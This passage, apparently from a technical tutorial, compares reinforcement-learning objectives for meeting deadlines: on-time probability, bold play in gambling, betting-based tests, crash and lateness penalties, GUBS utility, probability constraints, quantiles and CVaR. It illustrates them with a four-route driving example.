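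Some methods control the average length instead. *LACONIC* (2026) automatically adjusts the weight of its length penalty until the average is near a chosen budget, and it kept the average there for budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. An average of 1,000 tokens limits the total cost of a service, but half the answers could still miss a 1,000-token deadline, for example if half had 200 tokens and the other half had 1,800.

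An agent can also learn to manage a clock without any penalty for length. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to decide how long a game-playing program should search before each move. In their timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the network receives the remaining time as an input, and longer searches use up more of it. The network learned only from the outcomes of games, and the program played better with it than with any fixed search time. Deadline problems call for this design, in which the state includes the remaining budget and the reward depends on the result.

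*DUET* (2026) sets a fixed total number of tokens for generating answers over the whole training run, then decides which questions get more attempts and how long each attempt may be. With half the usual number of tokens, a model with 1.7 billion parameters became more accurate than with full-length GRPO training, and training was 2.51 times as fast. The total does not set a deadline for the model, but the limit on each attempt still affects which answers the model learns to give.

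### Measuring the on-time rate

An evaluation should report the on-time rate at several budgets, because a single success rate at the training limit doesn't show how a policy behaves under other deadlines. Qi and colleagues, for example, reported accuracy at 32 budgets.

If the policy ignores the budget, one set of runs is enough to evaluate it at every deadline. The evaluator continues each run until it reaches the goal or the longest deadline of interest, records the arrival times, and calculates the share of runs that arrived by each deadline. Runs that never arrive still count in the total. A policy that observes its remaining budget acts differently under each deadline, so it needs separate runs for each starting budget.

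Comparing two policies takes more runs than many evaluations use. To detect a difference between on-time probabilities p₁ and p₂ with separate episodes for each policy, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes per policy. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting one that exists.

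| On-time probabilities | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

An evaluator therefore needs about 7,500 episodes per policy to distinguish an on-time probability of 95% from one of 97% at each of five starting budgets. Even if a policy is never late in 300 episodes, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its on-time probability is at least 99%.

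In a simulator, the evaluator can reduce the number of episodes needed by testing both policies under the same conditions, such as the same traffic on the same day. Suppose that only the better policy is on time in 2.5% of these pairs of episodes, and only the worse policy is on time in 0.5%. The difference is again 2 percentage points, but about 590 pairs are enough to detect it.

These numbers apply to two finished policies. Two training runs of the same method can produce policies with different on-time probabilities, so showing that one method is better than another requires several training runs of each. Braun used 30 runs for each algorithm.

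## What the objective ignores, and how it is combined with other aims

A policy with the highest on-time probability can still be a poor choice, because this measure distinguishes outcomes only by whether they are on time. For example, a driver might have 30 minutes and a choice of four routes.

| Route | Travel time | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 18 minutes (85% of trips) or 50 minutes (15%) | $2 |
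| Tunnel | 29 minutes (97%) or 4 hours (3%) | $12 |
| Ring road | 26 minutes (95%) or 60 minutes (5%) | $6 |
| Coast road | Always 33 minutes | None |

The tunnel has the highest on-time probability, 97%, but a late driver arrives three and a half hours late. The ring road has an on-time probability of 95%, and a late driver arrives 30 minutes late. The tunnel would still rank first if it delayed late drivers by a whole day. The coast road makes the driver only 3 minutes late, but its on-time probability is 0, the same as for staying at home.

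The objective doesn't reward arriving early either. If the tunnel usually took 10 minutes instead of 29, its on-time probability would still be 97%. Tolls, damage and anything that happens after reaching the goal don't count unless the definition of success includes them. For example, a driver who scrapes a parked car but arrives on time has succeeded, as has a robot that falls over right after reaching its goal.

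The objective also encourages an agent that is running late to take any risk that raises its chance of arriving on time, because all failures count the same, however bad. This is why the frozen-lake agent walked past the holes when it had only 6 steps.

### Bold play at roulette

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed such risk-taking in a 1965 book on gambling. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* works through their main example, in which a gambler with 10 units wants to reach 20 before going broke. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability p = 18/38, the chance of red on an American roulette wheel.

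With bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Here the first bet decides the outcome, so the gambler succeeds with probability 18/38, or 47%. A gambler who bets one unit at a time, starting with x units and aiming for a, succeeds with probability

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1), where q = 1 − p.

For x = 10 and a = 20, this is 26%. The same formula gives 37% for bets of 2 units and 45% for bets of 5.

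Larger bets help because the casino keeps an average of 1/19 of every unit staked. The bold gambler stakes 10 units and loses 0.53 on average. The cautious gambler plays about 92 games and loses 4.83 on average. Both finish with either 0 or 20 units, so a larger average loss means a lower chance of finishing with 20.

Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, recounts Dubins and Savage's proof that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable. When the odds are favourable, small bets do better. For example, if each bet wins with probability 20/38, unit bets succeed 74% of the time and a single bold bet 53%. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* covers both cases with one rule for continuous play, maximising the average gain divided by the variance. For a stake of s and a win probability of p, this ratio is proportional to (2p − 1)/s, so large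 stakes are best when p is below one half and small stakes when it is above.

None of these results involves a deadline. If the gambler with favourable odds has only 10 rounds, unit bets succeed only if all 10 win, a probability of 0.16%. The single bold bet still succeeds 53% of the time, so a short deadline can make bold betting the better choice even when small bets would be better with unlimited time.

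The largest permitted bet isn't always best. Suppose a gambler with 49 units needs 100 and can stake at most 30 at a time. After losing 30, the gambler has 19, and three wins in a row bring the total to 38, 68 and then 98, just short of the target. After losing 29, the gambler has 20, and three wins bring it to 40, 70 and then 100. Schweinsberg explains that a slightly smaller first bet is better in such cases if wins are rare enough.

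### Gambling in a statistical test

Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) found the same pattern in statistical tests with a limited number of observations. Their paper, *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, uses a method that turns testing into betting. To test whether a coin is fair, a statistician starts with an imaginary $1, bets on each toss at fair odds, and rejects the idea that the coin is fair if the money reaches $20. If the coin is fair, the money reaches $20 with probability at most 5%, whatever the betting strategy. The statistician can therefore choose bets purely to maximise the chance of detecting a biased coin before the deadline.

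Without a deadline, the usual choice is the Kelly bet, which maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it multiplies wealth by 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails, and typically takes about 150 tosses to turn $1 into $20. If the statistician still has $1 with only 20 tosses left, the Kelly bet reaches $20 only if the first 17 tosses are all heads or 18 of the first 19 are, which has a probability of 0.00086. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.75 on heads and 0.25 on tails can reach $20 with six heads in a row, and succeeds with probability 0.13. Over a long series of tosses, however, this bet would typically shrink wealth by about 20% per toss.

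Caution is better when the bettor is ahead. In another example, five observations remain, and each favours the bettor with probability 0.99. The Kelly bet succeeds with probability 0.970, but a bet a quarter smaller succeeds with probability 0.999 because it leaves enough money to recover from one bad observation.

Taga and colleagues also trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated tests, with a reward of 1 for reaching the threshold by the deadline. It learned to bet half the Kelly amount when ahead, the Kelly amount when on schedule, and the maximum when behind or short of time. It had the highest probability of rejecting a false hypothesis on five of six sets of real measurements, and nearly the highest on the sixth. Voráček and Orabona had already proposed a method in 2025 that bets more aggressively as the deadline approaches.

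### Penalties for crashes and lateness

Maximising the probability of meeting a deadline can favour gambles that hurt people. Suppose a driver will certainly miss the deadline at normal speed, but speeding gives a 30% chance of arriving on time and a 5% chance of a crash. Defining success as arriving on time without crashing doesn't solve the problem, because a crash and a safe late arrival both score 0. Speeding then scores 0.30 and driving normally scores 0.

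*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) reports a similar weakness in its own method, which can give a safe failure and an unsafe one the same value. The remedy is to score a crash below a late arrival. If a crash scores −10, speeding scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so the driver should slow down. Any penalty above 6 is enough here, but other situations may need a larger one, so the designer has to decide how many missed deadlines are as bad as one crash.

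A penalty for each minute of lateness distinguishes short delays from long ones. Mean lateness is 1.5 minutes on the ring road, 3.0 on both the expressway and the coast road, and 6.3 in the tunnel. With this penalty, training episodes must continue past the deadline, because the agent still has a reason to hurry. Adding a second deadline is simpler. Requiring arrival within an hour on at least 99% of trips rules out the tunnel, but the designer has to choose the second time limit and its probability.

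### Rewards for finishing early

Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) show in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* that a hard deadline does little to reward speed. For normally distributed data with a known variance, the exact test most likely to reject by the deadline never rejects before the last observation, however strong the evidence is. They propose rewards that fall gradually with time, including the exponential e^(−t/τ), where τ sets how quickly the reward falls.

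This is the discounted success reward again, so it can favour speed over reliability. Clerico and colleagues derive a constant bet that approximately maximises this reward. For the 60% coin, the bet is certain to reach $20 eventually only if τ is at least about 50 tosses. With a smaller τ, the bet is so large that the statistician may never get there.

Taga and colleagues tried two rewards that favour early success, both based on t/N, the share of the time used. A reward of 1 − t/N led to earlier rejections but fewer of them by the deadline, while 1 + (1 − t/N) gave results in between. The designer can limit this loss by making the bonus smaller. With a reward of 1 + w(1 − t/N), every on-time run earns between 1 and 1 + w, so the policy with the highest reward achieves at least 1/(1 + w) of the best possible on-time probability. That bound is half for w = 1 and 99% for w = 0.01.

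### Reliability first, cost second

Another way to include cost is to maximise the probability of success and compare costs only between policies that tie. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, argue against this strict priority. In their example, a person can swim across a river above a waterfall or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Under strict priority, the person always takes the bridge because it is the only certain way across, even if walking part of the way and then swimming is almost as safe and has a much lower cost. They prove that strict priority can add an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

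Among the four routes, strict priority chooses the tunnel however high the toll. When an agent learns from experience, estimated probabilities almost never tie exactly, so cost has almost no effect on the choice unless the designer treats small differences as ties. The version that Freire and Delgado describe also averages cost only over successful runs, so it ignores the cost of failures.

### Trading probability against cost

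Freire and Delgado's alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), gives a run with total cost C the utility

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't.

They start from two axioms. The first is that any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't, whatever their costs. The second is that, of two runs that reach the goal, the one with the lower cost is better. Both hold if u falls as cost rises and stays between two limits, U_min and U_max, and if K is greater than U_max − U_min.

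The axioms compare individual runs. When choosing between policies, GUBS can accept a lower probability of success to save money, but only within a limit. It prefers a policy with success probability P′ to one with a higher probability P only if

P′/P > K / (K + U_max − U_min).

If u ranges over an interval of length 1, any K above 89 guarantees that a 90% chance of success at a cost of 1,000 beats an 89% chance at a cost of 1. A smaller K gives cost more influence. For the driver, let u be 1 − toll/20 for tolls of up to $20, and add K for arriving on time. With K = 10, the ring road scores 10.2 and the tunnel 10.1, so the driver takes the ring road, saving $6 but lowering the chance of arriving on time by 2 percentage points. With K above 15, the driver takes the tunnel.

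Freire and Delgado contrast this with charging a fixed penalty for failure. They show that for any penalty, there is some problem in which the agent prefers the less reliable policy because it saves enough money. GUBS can limit the loss of reliability in every problem because u is bounded. But a bounded u must flatten out, so it hardly distinguishes between very large costs. In their experiments, u(C) is e^(−0.1C), which falls to 0.007 at a cost of 50, so a cost of 200 is barely worse than a cost of 50. The first axiom is also debatable, since a traveller may prefer missing a $200 flight to paying $10,000 for a helicopter.

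The state must include the cost so far, because another dollar can matter more or less depending on how much the agent has already spent. If the cost is travel time and the starting budget is fixed, the agent can work out the time spent from the remaining budget. If the cost is tolls or fuel, the state needs another variable to track it.

### Requiring a minimum probability

A designer can instead set a required probability and minimise cost among the policies that meet it. If the driver must be on time in at least 80% of trips, the cheapest choice is the expressway at $2. If the requirement rises to 90%, the cheapest choice is the ring road at $6.

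When a policy must reach the goal on time with a required probability, the one with the lowest average travel time may be random. In the first example, a driver with 30 minutes can take the highway, which averages 25 minutes and is on time with probability 0.8, or the back road, which takes 28 minutes and is always on time. If the requirement is 90%, choosing between them by a coin toss meets it with an average of 26.5 minutes. A policy can also meet the requirement while giving up on trips that start badly. In the two-leg trip with 30 minutes, a traveller who needs only a 50% chance of arriving on time can take the slow road after a fast first leg and abandon every other trip.

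A learning method by So, Ge and Fan trains an agent to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states at the lowest total cost, in problems where actions have predictable results. They include the remaining cost budget in the state, train the agent on many budgets, and then search for the smallest budget with which it can succeed. The method's costs were up to 57% lower than those of earlier methods with similar success rates. In one task, the agent swung a pendulum back and forth for longer to save energy. They also tried many reward weights with a standard algorithm, and none matched the new method's combination of success rate and cost.

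*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to random environments, where the agent must succeed with probability at least p but has no deadline. The method uses discounting, which makes slow successes look unlikely, and corrects for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. At γ = 0.99, a certain success after 100 steps has a value of 0.37 before the correction and 1 after it.

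The corrected number is only an estimate, and it can be too low because the method also subtracts a penalty for entering unsafe states. If an agent reaches the goal on its next step with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes, the equation gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after the correction. In this case, the agent would need at least an 80% chance of reaching the goal to meet a nominal requirement of 60%.

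In two robot tasks with random disturbances, the method had lower costs and higher success rates than the alternatives. In two tasks without disturbances, it reached the goal in 78% and 89% of runs, compared with 62% and 74% for So and colleagues' method after the same amount of training. Pan and colleagues varied the requirement, p, for a hopping robot. With p = 0, the robot barely moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 to 1 raised the cost sharply but added little reliability.

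Probability requirements can also prevent learning from settling on a policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki) gives an example in which an agent aims to finish quickly but must fail no more than 85% of the time. It can go left, which is quick and risky, or right, and it may face the same choice again later. Always going left fails 89% of the time, and always going right fails 59% of the time. While the agent's policy is to go right, going left once and then right every time after appears to fail only 82% of the time, so the agent switches to left. It then finds that always going left exceeds the limit and switches back, and this repeats forever.

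Their remedy is to keep excluding an action once it has broken the limit, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. When the task has a deadline and the state includes a clock, this particular loop disappears, because going left now and going left later are separate decisions and the algorithm can compute the later one first.

These methods aim for a good final policy, but the agent may fail often while it is learning. In *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024) require a minimum probability of completing a time-limited task in every training episode. Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between a policy designed to complete the task and one that is learning to collect reward. If the first policy succeeds 95% of the time and the requirement is 80%, using it in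 85% of episodes is enough even if the other policy always fails, but that leaves 15% of episodes for learning to collect reward. The designer must also know in advance which outcomes of each action are possible and which are very likely.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

The on-time probability starts from a time budget and asks how likely the agent is to meet it. A quantile objective asks the inverse question. The 95% quantile of the arrival time is the shortest budget b for which

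P(T ≤ b) ≥ 0.95.

The 95% quantile of travel time is 26 minutes for the ring road and 29 for the tunnel, so a driver who wants to leave as late as possible and still be 95% sure of arriving on time should choose the ring road. As described earlier, a planner can find the best quantile by solving a series of deadline problems. But the quantile doesn't depend on how long the slowest 5% of trips take, so it is the same whether the tunnel closes for four hours or a day.

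Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, includes those trips. At the 95% level, it is the average arrival time in the slowest 5% of trips. For the tunnel, these are the 3% that take 240 minutes and another 2% that take 29, so the CVaR is (3 × 240 + 2 × 29)/5 = 156 minutes. An equivalent formula is

CVaR = min_b { b + E[max(T − b, 0)] / 0.05 }.

For each b, minimising the expression means minimising mean lateness relative to b, which an agent with a clock can learn to do from ordinary rewards. The designer then chooses the b that gives the lowest total.

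CVaR is infinite if the agent has any chance of never arriving, so the designer may need to cap the arrival time. CVaR is also harder to estimate than a mean, because an estimate for the slowest 5% of runs uses only 50 of every 1,000.

Pan and colleagues report that CPPO, which limits the CVaR of total cost, was too cautious in their tasks and in some cases rarely reached the goal. But they set CPPO's cost limit to the average cost that their own method achieved. A limit on the average of the worst outcomes is much stricter than the same limit on the overall average, so the comparison doesn't show that CVaR itself is unsuitable.

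The table compares the objectives on the four routes. Times are in minutes, and a dash means that the route doesn't meet the requirement.

| Objective | Expressway | Tunnel | Ring road | Coast road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean time | 22.8 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 33.0 | Expressway |
| Highest on-time probability | 85% | 97% | 95% | 0% | Tunnel |
| On-time probability first, toll second | 85%, $2 | 97%, $12 | 95%, $6 | 0%, $0 | Tunnel |
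| Lowest toll with at least 80% on time | $2 | $12 | $6 | – | Expressway |
| Lowest toll with at least 90% on time | – | $12 | $6 | – | Ring road |
| Highest GUBS utility, K = 10 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 1.0 | Ring road |
| Lowest mean lateness | 3.0 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Ring road |
| Lowest 95% quantile | 50 | 29 | 26 | 33 | Ring road |
| Lowest 95% CVaR | 50 | 156 | 60 | 33 | Coast road |

CVaR favours the coast road because its worst trips are shorter than the worst trips on any other route. But neither CVaR nor the quantile takes the 30-minute deadline into account, and someone who had to arrive within 30 minutes to catch a flight would miss it every time on the coast road.

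### When the on-time probability is enough

Maximising the on-time probability alone is right when lateness carries a fixed penalty and nothing else matters. If every late arrival incurs a penalty L, the average loss is L × P(T > b), so the policy with the highest on-time probability has the lowest loss, whatever the size of L. A traveller with a non-refundable ticket for the last flight of the day is close to this case. If another flight left two hours later, the length of the delay would matter.

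If the routes also have different tolls, the driver can minimise the toll plus L × P(T > b), where L is a fixed penalty for being late. Freire and Delgado criticise this penalty, but it is reasonable for someone who can put a price on being late. The coast road is best if L is below about $2.35, the expressway from there to $40, the ring road from $40 to $300, and the tunnel above $300.

The statistical test fits the pure objective well if the number of observations is fixed and nobody needs the result early. The betting rules limit false alarms, and losing imaginary money does no harm. If each observation is expensive or delays a treatment, the reward should include the value of stopping early.
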